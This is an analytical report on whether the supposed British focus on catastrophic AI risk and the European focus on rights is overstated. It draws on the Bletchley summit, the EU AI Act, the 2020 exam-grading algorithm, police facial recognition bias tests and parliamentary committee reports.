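# Is the Split Between Britain and Continental Europe over AI Risk Overstated?

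## The claim that Britain worries about risk and the continent about rights

Commentators often reduce the difference between British and European Union policy on artificial intelligence (AI) to a single contrast. They say that Britain treats AI as a source of catastrophic risk, while continental Europe treats it as a threat to fundamental rights. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as from mass-casualty weapons or from a loss of control in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Fundamental rights are the legally protected rights that the EU lists in its Charter, such as privacy, equal treatment and free expression.

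The contrast between risk and rights is a claim about framing, the choice of which harms to present as the main problem. Framing affects which remedies seem relevant. An official who fears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon will want government scientists to test the model before release, while one who fears that software will wrongly cut off people's welfare payments will want audits, appeals and a regulator that can issue fines.

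### Autumn 2023

The contrast took its present shape in the autumn of 2023, when the British government held a summit on the dangers of advanced AI while EU negotiators were trying to finish a law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that May. They discussed existential risk, the extreme form of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. By October he was pressing other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that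 AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet.

The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's official introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused on two dangers from these models, misuse (for example in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control. It also named misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but left them to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy. The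 summit produced a joint declaration, a plan for governments to help test new models before release, and a commission for a scientific report on frontier AI. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* noted that binding regulation was not among the goals, and Sunak had said in advance that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

Negotiations over the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, were nearing their end when the British summit opened. Negotiators for the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states met on 24 October 2023, eight days before the summit, and planned to meet again on 6 December. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that they agreed how to classify high-risk uses of AI but then disagreed over how to regulate the underlying large models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators,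 wanted the EU to present its own alternative to the British summit. "We want to be able to put our chip on the table", he said in remarks that appear in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, referring to regulation that protects fundamental rights. The negotiators reached a political agreement that December.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, contrasted a British government that was avoiding legislation with an EU that was hurrying to complete it. This contrast is about how much law each side wanted, and it doesn't show which harms each had in mind.

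### The summit's critics

The clearest continental statement of the risk-versus-rights contrast came from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that tracks automated decisions about welfare, credit and policing. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written the week after the summit, Marsh complained that the event had focused on "hypothetical futures" and praised the AI Act as a law that "pays heed to immediate harms and human rights". Marsh thought governments should attend to speculative threats to national security, and did not call frontier risks imaginary. The objection was about attention and power, because catastrophic risk already had rich and well-connected advocates. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. Marsh argued that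 governments should counter that imbalance.

How far the argument applies depends on whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. It plainly does at a two-day meeting, but it may not across a whole government. Marsh's own proposals suggest this, since they include using the summit's agreement on model testing to strengthen checks under the AI Act. According to the chair's summary, summit participants also held that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms, and many wanted current harms tackled with equal urgency. The host wrote that summary and had an interest in looking inclusive, but it still shows that the objection came up at the summit.

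Continental irritation with the Bletchley summit was partly about industrial policy, and it is a mistake to attribute all of it to concern for rights. *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), from IRIS, a Paris institute for international affairs, argued that an agenda of extreme risks suited the largest technology companies because it pointed towards licensing systems that would slow down smaller and open-source competitors. IRIS wanted more attention to unreliable models and manipulation, but fundamental rights play almost no part in its case. It also criticised the AI Act for being too complex and for having been drafted before the boom in language models.

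The complaint also came from Britain and the United States. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by three British bodies: the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for attention to people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or are profiled by lenders based on their postcode. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) includes the letter and comments from its organisers. One of them, Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, said that British public bodies were already using automated systems in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, published on the summit's opening day by the free-expression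 group ARTICLE 19, urged Britain to roll back mass surveillance. In a speech at the US embassy in London, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks.

At Bletchley, Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, spoke of risk as well as rights. She compared AI with quantum physics, which had led to both nuclear energy and the atomic bomb, and urged governments to act fast (Euronews, 2023). She also described plans for a European AI Office that would oversee the most advanced models and have enforcement powers.

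The idea that the continent worries about rights has a separate, more academic origin. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, describe a scholarly consensus that fundamental rights drive EU technology law, and name Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023) as its most influential statement. Bradford associates the EU with rights, the United States with markets and China with state control, but Britain is not one of her three empires. The contrast between Britain and the continent therefore combines her theory with a set of complaints about one British summit, and neither was meant to compare Britain with its neighbours.

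### Why "risk" and "safety" are poor labels

Lawyers and officials routinely describe the AI Act as "risk-based". It sorts AI systems into four tiers: minimal risk (such as spam filters), limited risk (such as chatbots), high risk, and unacceptable risk, which the EU bans. Dorobantu points out in *EU and UK approaches to AI regulation* that British policy is risk-based too, since regulators are supposed to apply their principles more strictly where the risk is greater. Judged by that label alone, both the EU and Britain are concerned with risk.

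The Act mostly uses "risk" in a different sense from the British one, however. Its stated purpose, which the blog post *Aligned yet different* (2025) reproduces, includes "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" alongside a working internal market. A high-risk system is therefore one that can harm health and safety, such as a medical device or a toy, or one that can harm rights. Solicitors Journal's *How the EU and UK diverge in regulating AI* gives crime analytics, entitlement to state benefits, creditworthiness and recruitment as examples of uses that can harm rights. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" under the Act but fell outside the two risks on the agenda at Bletchley. The Act's separate rules on "systemic risk" from the most capable models come closer to the British usage.

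Mei and Sag go further and deny that the EU's rules are really about rights. In their reading, rights are the rhetoric of a system meant to manage risk and keep institutions stable. The Maltese lawyer Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, takes up their argument and calls the EU's system administrative ordering "dressed as rights protection". They are right that much of the Act consists of duties on companies to assess and document their systems, but it is less clear that these duties reveal the Act's purpose. A duty to check recruitment software for bias protects applicants even if none of them goes to court. And because Mei and Sag compare the EU with the United States, in fields such as privacy, healthcare and employment, their evidence cannot show that the EU cares less about rights than Britain does.

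The word "safety" is similarly ambiguous. The British government's introduction to the summit defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to individuals as well as nations, including psychological and economic harm. Rough (2026) still uses that definition in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, and notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are. Under this definition a biased lending algorithm is a safety problem, but the summit's organisers excluded it by narrowing the agenda. Other writers associate safety with the EU instead of Britain. Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain as steering between an American focus on growth and "an EU-style focus on safety", and City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* calls the EU's framework "safety-first".

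Online safety is the British policy term for protecting users, especially children, from illegal or harmful online content. It has little to do with frontier AI as the summit understood it, and Britain and the EU take similar approaches to it. In *UK-EU Alignment and Divergence*, Barnard, Dayan and colleagues (2026) judge Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act "different but broadly equivalent", with the British law in some ways stricter on protecting children. The regulators have also arranged joint training and studies on the protection of minors, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Counting how often British ministers say "safety" would therefore prove nothing, because the count would mix online safety with warnings about loss of control.

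### Which Britain, which continent

"Britain" and "the continent" each cover several actors whose views need to be considered separately. The continent includes more than the EU institutions. Norway, for example, adopts a good deal of EU law but is not a member, so a Norwegian minister's warning is evidence of continental opinion but not of the Commission's views. Member states do not always agree with Brussels either. IRIS noted that at the time of the summit, many governments, including those of France and Germany, had begun to see the AI Act as a threat to European AI development.

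"Britain" usually means the British government, and often one prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories of the open letter, members of Parliament and the courts are British too. If campaigners in London and Berlin make the same complaint about the same summit, their disagreement with Sunak is not between Britain and the continent.

The contrast also fits 2023 much better than the years before or after it, because the British government's priorities have changed. Ritchie and colleagues show that British official discussion before ChatGPT centred on bias, transparency and jobs. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Catastrophic risk became the main concern in 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which Niestadt (2025), in *EU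 and UK approaches to AI*, describes as a move away from bias and discrimination and towards dangers such as weapons development. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees a retreat from AI safety as a whole, in line with Washington. That same month Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit, while the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, regretted in *The Paris Summit* the turn away from safety and the statement's lack of substantial safety commitments. In October 2026 ministers under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, were still working out which risks to target, according to Breese (2026) in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*.

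### Three versions of the claim

People who repeat the contrast can mean at least three things by it, and evidence that sinks one may leave another untouched.

The mildest version of the claim is that British officials talk more about catastrophe and EU officials more about rights. The right evidence is speeches, strategies and agendas of the same kind and date. The usual comparison doesn't meet that standard, because it sets a short diplomatic meeting, which its hosts deliberately kept narrow, against a general statute for a market of 27 countries. A fairer comparison would put Sunak's speeches beside von der Leyen's, and British domestic policy beside the AI Act. This version of the claim would be weaker if the gap closed under such matching, or if it appeared only under one prime minister.

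A stronger version of the claim is that British law and money go mainly to catastrophic risk, and EU law and money mainly to rights. British spending gives this some support. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce that became the safety institute, far more than the EU or the United States gave their equivalents. British law does not support it, since in 2023 Britain had no AI statute, only five non-binding principles, including fairness, for existing regulators. Labour promised in 2024 to bind the few companies building the most powerful models, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the government was still putting international agreement ahead of a domestic law. Binding EU rules on catastrophic risk would count heavily against this version, and so would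 enforceable British protections against discrimination or misuse of personal data. Many of those protections are in laws without "AI" in the title. Barnard and colleagues note, for instance, that ministers dropped plans for a radical loosening of the data protection rules that Britain had inherited from the EU.

Barnard and colleagues also call AI the clearest case of British divergence from the EU. This does not quite support the commitments version, because the divergence they describe is between flexible guidance and detailed legal duties, and a country can regulate lightly across every kind of harm.

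The strongest version of the claim is that Britain ignores rights and the continent ignores catastrophe. Some of the summit's critics came close to saying this about Britain. The claim is so sweeping that a few solid counterexamples on each side would refute it. A court ruling, a parliamentary inquiry, a law in force or a public body with a budget would count, but a single speech by a backbencher would not. There is already some reason to doubt the claim, since Sunak gave the new institute a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and Britain and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. But this is also the easiest version to refute, and a difference of emphasis could still be real even if Britain had a long record of fighting biased algorithms and the continent had many politicians worried about extinction.

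## British disputes over biased algorithms, from exam grades to police facial recognition

Between 7 and 17 August 2020, British authorities gave up or lost three disputes over automated systems. The Home Office, the interior ministry, suspended a tool that sorted visa applications. The Court of Appeal ruled against a police force's use of facial recognition. Ministers then abandoned a formula that had just set the A-level grades of school leavers across England. All three disputes involved complaints of algorithmic bias, meaning that an automated system treats some groups systematically worse than others. None involved frontier AI, and the exam formula used ordinary statistics that a person could reproduce in a spreadsheet.

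### How the exam formula worked

The government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and promised pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked schools to predict every pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the predictions would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide most university places, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Some schools had predicted more generously than others, so using the predictions would have penalised pupils whose teachers were cautious. Ofqual thought teachers were better at ranking pupils than at predicting grades, so for most classes it kept the ranking and ignored the predictions.

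The school's past results replaced the prediction. For each grade, Ofqual calculated

$$P = c + r(q - p)$$

where $P$ is the share of this year's class that should reach that grade or better. The starting point, $c$, is the share of the school's recent pupils who reached it in that subject. The bracket adjusts for a stronger or weaker class. Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by their earlier exam results (for A-level pupils, their GCSEs, taken at 16) and worked out how often pupils in each band reached each grade. Applying those national rates to this year's class gives $q$, and applying them to the school's past pupils gives $p$. Some pupils had no earlier results on record, so $r$ shrinks the adjustment: it is the proportion of pupils with a record, in either the past or the present group, whichever is lower.

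Exam boards then laid the teachers' ranking over the predicted shares. If the formula allowed three A grades, the top three pupils got them.

Suppose a state school has 20 pupils taking A-level chemistry this year and entered 60 over the previous three years. Of those 60, none got an A*, 10% got an A or better, 30% a B or better, 60% a C or better, 85% a D or better and 95% an E or better. This year's pupils have somewhat better GCSEs, so $q$ exceeds $p$ by five percentage points at grades A to D and equals it at A* and E. Every pupil has a GCSE record, so $r$ is 1. The shares become 15% at A or better, 35% at B or better, 65% at C or better and 90% at D or better, and stay at 95% at E or better. The 20 pupils therefore get three As, four Bs, six Cs, five Ds, one E and one U (a fail).

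| Invented pupil | Rank in class | Teacher's prediction | Formula's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 1 | A* | A |
| Ben | 4 | A | B |
| Chloe | 8 | B | C |
| Dev | 20 | D | U |

Amira cannot get an A*, however good she is, because nobody at her school got one in the past three years, and Dev fails because someone at the school usually does. Ofqual then set the final cut-offs so that national results matched a national prediction, which could still change the grades of pupils close to a boundary. The method did not use Amira's or Dev's own work, and even their GCSE results counted only as part of the class average.

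### Small classes, and who lost

Because a school's past results are a poor guide to a class of four, Ofqual treated small entries differently. It measured the size of each entry using the harmonic mean of the current and past numbers of pupils, an average that stays low if either number is low. If the size was below five, pupils got their teacher's prediction. Between five and 15, the school's results blended the prediction with the formula, with equal weight on each at a size of ten. A school with no past entries in a subject counted as size zero, so Amira would have kept her A* if she had taken chemistry at such a school.

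The rule was statistically defensible but had an awkward social effect. Ofqual knew that the predictions were generous and that small classes would keep more of that generosity. It considered lowering everyone else's grades to compensate, but decided against it because that would have penalised pupils in large classes for the leniency shown to others. But the rule affected many A-level pupils. In 2019 data, about 18.5% of A-level entries came from classes of 15 or fewer on this measure, against about 1% in the GCSE subjects with the most entries. Private schools tend to have smaller A-level classes than state schools and colleges, so their pupils benefited more often.

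When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted, most of them by one grade, and around 2% were higher. Ofqual's results-day figures showed that the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on the previous year in private schools, 2 points in comprehensive schools and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. Compared with teachers' predictions, the formula cut the share of pupils with a C or better by 10.4 points among the poorest third and 8.3 points among the richest third. This last gap isn't clear evidence of bias, because teachers may have been more generous to poorer pupils.

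Ofqual had tested for bias. Using 2019 results, it compared its predictions for each school with pupils' actual results and checked whether the errors grew with the share of girls, poorer pupils, ethnic minority pupils and other groups. It found small effects, the largest in GCSE history, where a share of white pupils on free school meals ten percentage points higher was associated with an overprediction of 1.6 points at grade 4. The method also put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, though for this test Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten entries and assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly.

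These tests compared groups of pupils, but pupils were complaining about their own grades. Predictions can be right on average for every ethnic group and income band and still be too low for a brilliant pupil in a school with poor results. One low grade can also lose someone a university place. Correspondence published by Schools Week (2021) includes a warning, sent before results day, that pupils would be judged on their schools' records and "not on individual merit", and that the method would hurt improving schools. Ofqual had considered the effect on improving schools too. According to a leaflet for schools, it left trends out because it thought few schools improved steadily enough over three years for a model to predict a fourth.

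Pupils protested outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and Scotland dropped a similar system on 11 August. England followed on 17 August, when the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead, as Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher kept it, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Political pressure from families who thought the formula unfair defeated it before any court had ruled on it, and ministers accepted a large rise in top grades to end the dispute.

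### The court ruling and the visa tool

The facial recognition case did produce a ruling. Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces and comparing them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff, sued with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost on every ground in the lower court. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

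One was privacy, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. A public authority may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The judges held that the rules left too much to individual officers, because no clear guidance covered where police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force's data protection assessment was therefore also deficient, because the force had written it assuming that it was not infringing Article 8.

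The remaining successful ground was about bias. The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider in advance whether a policy could have a discriminatory effect. The lower court had excused South Wales Police because nobody had suggested in 2017 that the software might be biased. The Court of Appeal reversed this, ruling that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was. The judges added that they had seen no clear evidence of bias in the software.

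The ruling was narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because its potential benefits were large and its effect on him was minor. They did not ban the technology, and a force with better rules and a proper equality check could use it again. Still, Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain leaves the protection of rights to the continent. The privacy ground rests on a convention that Britain shares with the other members of the Council of Europe, but the equality duty comes from a British statute.

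The visa dispute ended before a court ruled on it. Since 2015 the Home Office had used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. Red applications got more scrutiny and took longer. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, argued that this was race discrimination. They also argued that the tool reinforced its own bias, because officials refused more applicants from suspect countries and those refusals then helped to justify the suspicion. The Home Office suspended the tool from 7 August 2020 and promised a redesign that would look at its use of nationality, but did not accept that the tool was unlawful. Without a ruling, the case is good evidence of what British campaigners argue and what the Home Office would rather not defend in court, but not of what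 the law requires.

That November a government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions in recruitment, lending, policing and local government. Ministers had commissioned it well before the summer's disputes, consistent with the early British focus on bias that Ritchie and colleagues describe. Its main recommendation was to require public bodies to publish information about any algorithm that significantly influences important decisions about people. The government responded with a standard disclosure form, which it later made compulsory for central departments through policy rather than statute.

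### What the official tests found

The judges in *Bridges* had asked for enquiries into bias. The most detailed official answer concerns a different police system, which searches the Police National Database. Officers use it after a crime to compare a photograph, such as one from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) puts its use at around 25,000 searches a month.

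The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how Britain's measurement institute tested facial recognition software. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. When the volunteer's own picture was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The software returns only faces that score above a similarity threshold. But when the volunteer's picture was absent, any face it returned was wrong, and at a threshold of 0.8 the share of these searches that produced a false candidate varied greatly by group.

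| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The false match rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people, but that ratio is imprecise. The whole test included fewer than 4,000 such searches, so the 0.04% rate for white people can represent hardly more than one false match. The gap is clearly large, though, and Black women account for almost all of it, which a comparison by ethnicity alone would have hidden.

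Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then found the right person in only about 92% of searches. This rate also varied, from 98% for Asian people to 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Police therefore have to choose between missing more suspects and wrongly listing more innocent people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

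The harm from a false match depends on how officers use the list of candidates, and the risk falls on people already in the database rather than the unknown person in the photograph. The Home Office stresses that trained staff check every candidate and that investigators must find other evidence before acting. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that this did not always happen. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results and taken inappropriate action.

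Live facial recognition has done better in tests. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research group, noted that the system the Metropolitan Police tested in 2023 showed no significant differences by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased and disproportionately affected Black people, Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports similar results from a later test of a rival product, with no significant differences at the upper two of three thresholds. Police can change the threshold, so whether these systems are biased depends partly on the setting they choose. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras over possible accuracy and bias problems, according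 to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), an article by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

An unbiased algorithm would not end the dispute either, because officers choose whose face to scan. In 2025 South Wales Police, which lost the Bridges case, used phones to check the faces of 257 adults and 14 children. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those selected, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested there, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures through a freedom of information request.

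Official testing of welfare software is much less informative. The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its fairness analysis from February 2024 found a statistically significant disparity in outcomes linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, but the department had blacked out the details. Outsiders could not tell which age groups the model wrongly flagged more often, or by how much, and the analysis did not cover race or sex. The department said that staff always make the final decision and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. There are therefore no British error rates available for comparing the fairness of these checks with that of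 the checks in the Dutch benefits scandal.

### What ministers have put first

The cases above show that British judges, regulators and campaigners treat biased software as a matter of rights, but not that ministers do. In every case, a public body was already using the system when outsiders forced the issue, and the Home Office was slow to apply *Bridges* to the police database. The judges ruled in August 2020 that a force must look into possible bias. The Home Office upgraded the database's face search the following year, commissioned the independent test in the winter of 2023, and published the results in December 2025. The regulator learned of the bias only about a week before publication, which its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents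 elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

The Home Office then bought a replacement algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, according to its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). On 4 November 2026 it announced a law on police use of facial recognition, compulsory independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Parliament has not yet passed the law. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office concedes that the existing rules form a "vast patchwork", which is close to what the judges had objected to six years earlier. The same announcement includes £11 million to triple the number of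 live facial recognition vans and describes the technology as the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Ministers want to use it much more and see safeguards as a way to keep the public's consent, which makes their commitment to rights subordinate to that expansion.

The government's white paper of March 2023 set out five non-binding principles for AI. Under the fairness principle, AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights or discriminate unfairly. Other principles covered transparency and the ability to contest a decision, so on paper British policy paid considerable attention to rights a few months before the Bletchley summit. But a person whom an algorithm treats unfairly cannot sue under the white paper, and has to rely on the Equality Act, data protection law or the Human Rights Act. Those laws are binding, and Bridges won his facial recognition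 case with them. The white paper's weakness therefore reflects the government's reluctance to legislate on AI more than indifference to discrimination.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is better evidence that ministers will give up some protection for convenience. Under the rules Britain inherited from the EU, an organisation could not make a significant decision about someone by computer alone unless a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Act lets organisations automate such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided they tell the person, allow them to object and offer a human review. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An applicant turned down by a bank's software can still challenge the decision afterwards, but the bank no longer needs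 one of the three earlier justifications before automating it.

The importance of this change is easy to overstate. Both the old rule and the new one apply only where no human is meaningfully involved, and officials can say with some justification that a person made the final decision on every visa, arrest and benefit claim described here. Only the exam grades came close to being decided by formula alone. For the other systems, the equality duty and the right to privacy mattered more than the rule on automated decisions, and the Act left both in place. The direction of the change still counts against the government, especially as the Act became law only four months after the renamed AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit.

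## What British parliamentary committees have said about AI harms

Lawsuits and protests forced ministers to deal with biased software in exams, visas and policing. Parliament applies pressure more slowly, through select committees, which are small cross-party groups of MPs, members of the House of Lords or both that take evidence and publish recommendations. The government has two months to reply but can reject every recommendation, and a committee cannot make law. Committee reports therefore show what well-informed British politicians worry about but are a poor guide to what Britain will do.

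A committee's remit also affects what it finds, since a human rights committee will probably find human rights problems. Of four major inquiries between 2023 and 2026, the two oldest, by the Commons science committee and the Lords communications committee, are the most useful tests of the risk-versus-rights contrast, because those committees were free to put almost any harm first.

### Two committees that did not share Sunak's priorities

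The science committee published an interim report at the end of August 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, listing twelve challenges for AI governance. The first three were bias, privacy and misrepresentation, meaning fakes that show people saying things they never said. Then came access to data, access to computing power, "black box" systems whose results nobody can explain, open-source code, copyright, liability, jobs, international coordination and, last, existential risk. The MPs may not have intended a strict ranking, but only one of their twelve challenges was the kind of danger that Sunak was about to put at the centre of the summit.

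The MPs also asked for a narrow AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans for the coming session, partly because they feared that EU and American rules would otherwise become the default. The speech didn't include one. By the time the committee published its final report, *Governance of AI*, in May 2024, ministers had confirmed that they would keep to the white paper's non-binding principles. The MPs urged the government to increase public trust in AI, but Sunak had just called an election, which he lost.

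The Lords committee criticised the government more sharply. After studying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, it concluded in February 2024 that ministers had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that the peers thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and cared more about near-term dangers such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation. They thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and they wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

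In the House of Lords (2024) report, the peers wanted the government to do more to promote AI as well as to tackle near-term harms, and they feared that Britain would otherwise depend on foreign technology companies. Their other main worries were that a few large firms would dominate the market and shape its regulation, and that some firms were using copyrighted work without permission and "reaping vast financial rewards". These concerns are closer to the industrial complaint that IRIS made in Paris than to AlgorithmWatch's defence of people subject to automated decisions, so the report is not a victory for the rights side.

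techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* lists recommendations for accredited standards, common auditing methods, powers for some regulators to investigate and punish, and a legal review of liability. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the peers also criticised the slow progress on the white paper. Days later, the government responded to the public consultation on that white paper. It offered regulators £10 million to build expertise but no new powers, and it accepted that the most capable models would eventually need legislation, once people understood the risks better.

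### A human rights inquiry that reached superintelligence

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is the fullest British statement of the case for rights. The committee of MPs and peers began its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and published the report on 14 September 2026. It put equality and non-discrimination first, privacy second and the right to an effective remedy third. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

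The committee's main legal complaint is that most of the relevant British law applies when an organisation uses an AI system, so an employer that buys a recruitment tool can be liable for a fault that only the developer could have found. The committee wants duties for everyone in the supply chain, with heavier duties for those with more control and where the possible harm is worse. It also rejects officials' defence of the visa and benefits systems on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. In its summary of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement.

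Rijo (2026) sets out the committee's 20 formal recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. They call for an AI bill that would sort systems by risk, require prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights, and create an independent regulator. It would ban subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. Much of this resembles the EU AI Act, which the committee calls a possible "useful point of departure" for the duties on companies. The bill would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which Britain has not yet ratified.

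The Joint Committee on Human Rights also proposes banning very powerful AI systems that could cause widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control, because of "the very serious human rights risks". It names as candidates artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. One of its witnesses, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, had told the committee to separate "mundane issues" such as privacy and algorithmic bias from existential risk. The committee instead covered both in one proposed law and treated loss of control as a threat to human rights.

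This is strong evidence against the idea that people must choose between the two concerns, though the superintelligence ban was not the committee's main message. The ban takes up very little of the 233-paragraph report, and the committee's summary of its recommendations omits it. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has pursued the ban separately. On 8 September, six days before the report appeared, he introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, in a letter that the campaign group ControlAI published. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government refused. Roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses signed the letter, which is enough to take seriously but far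 from a majority.

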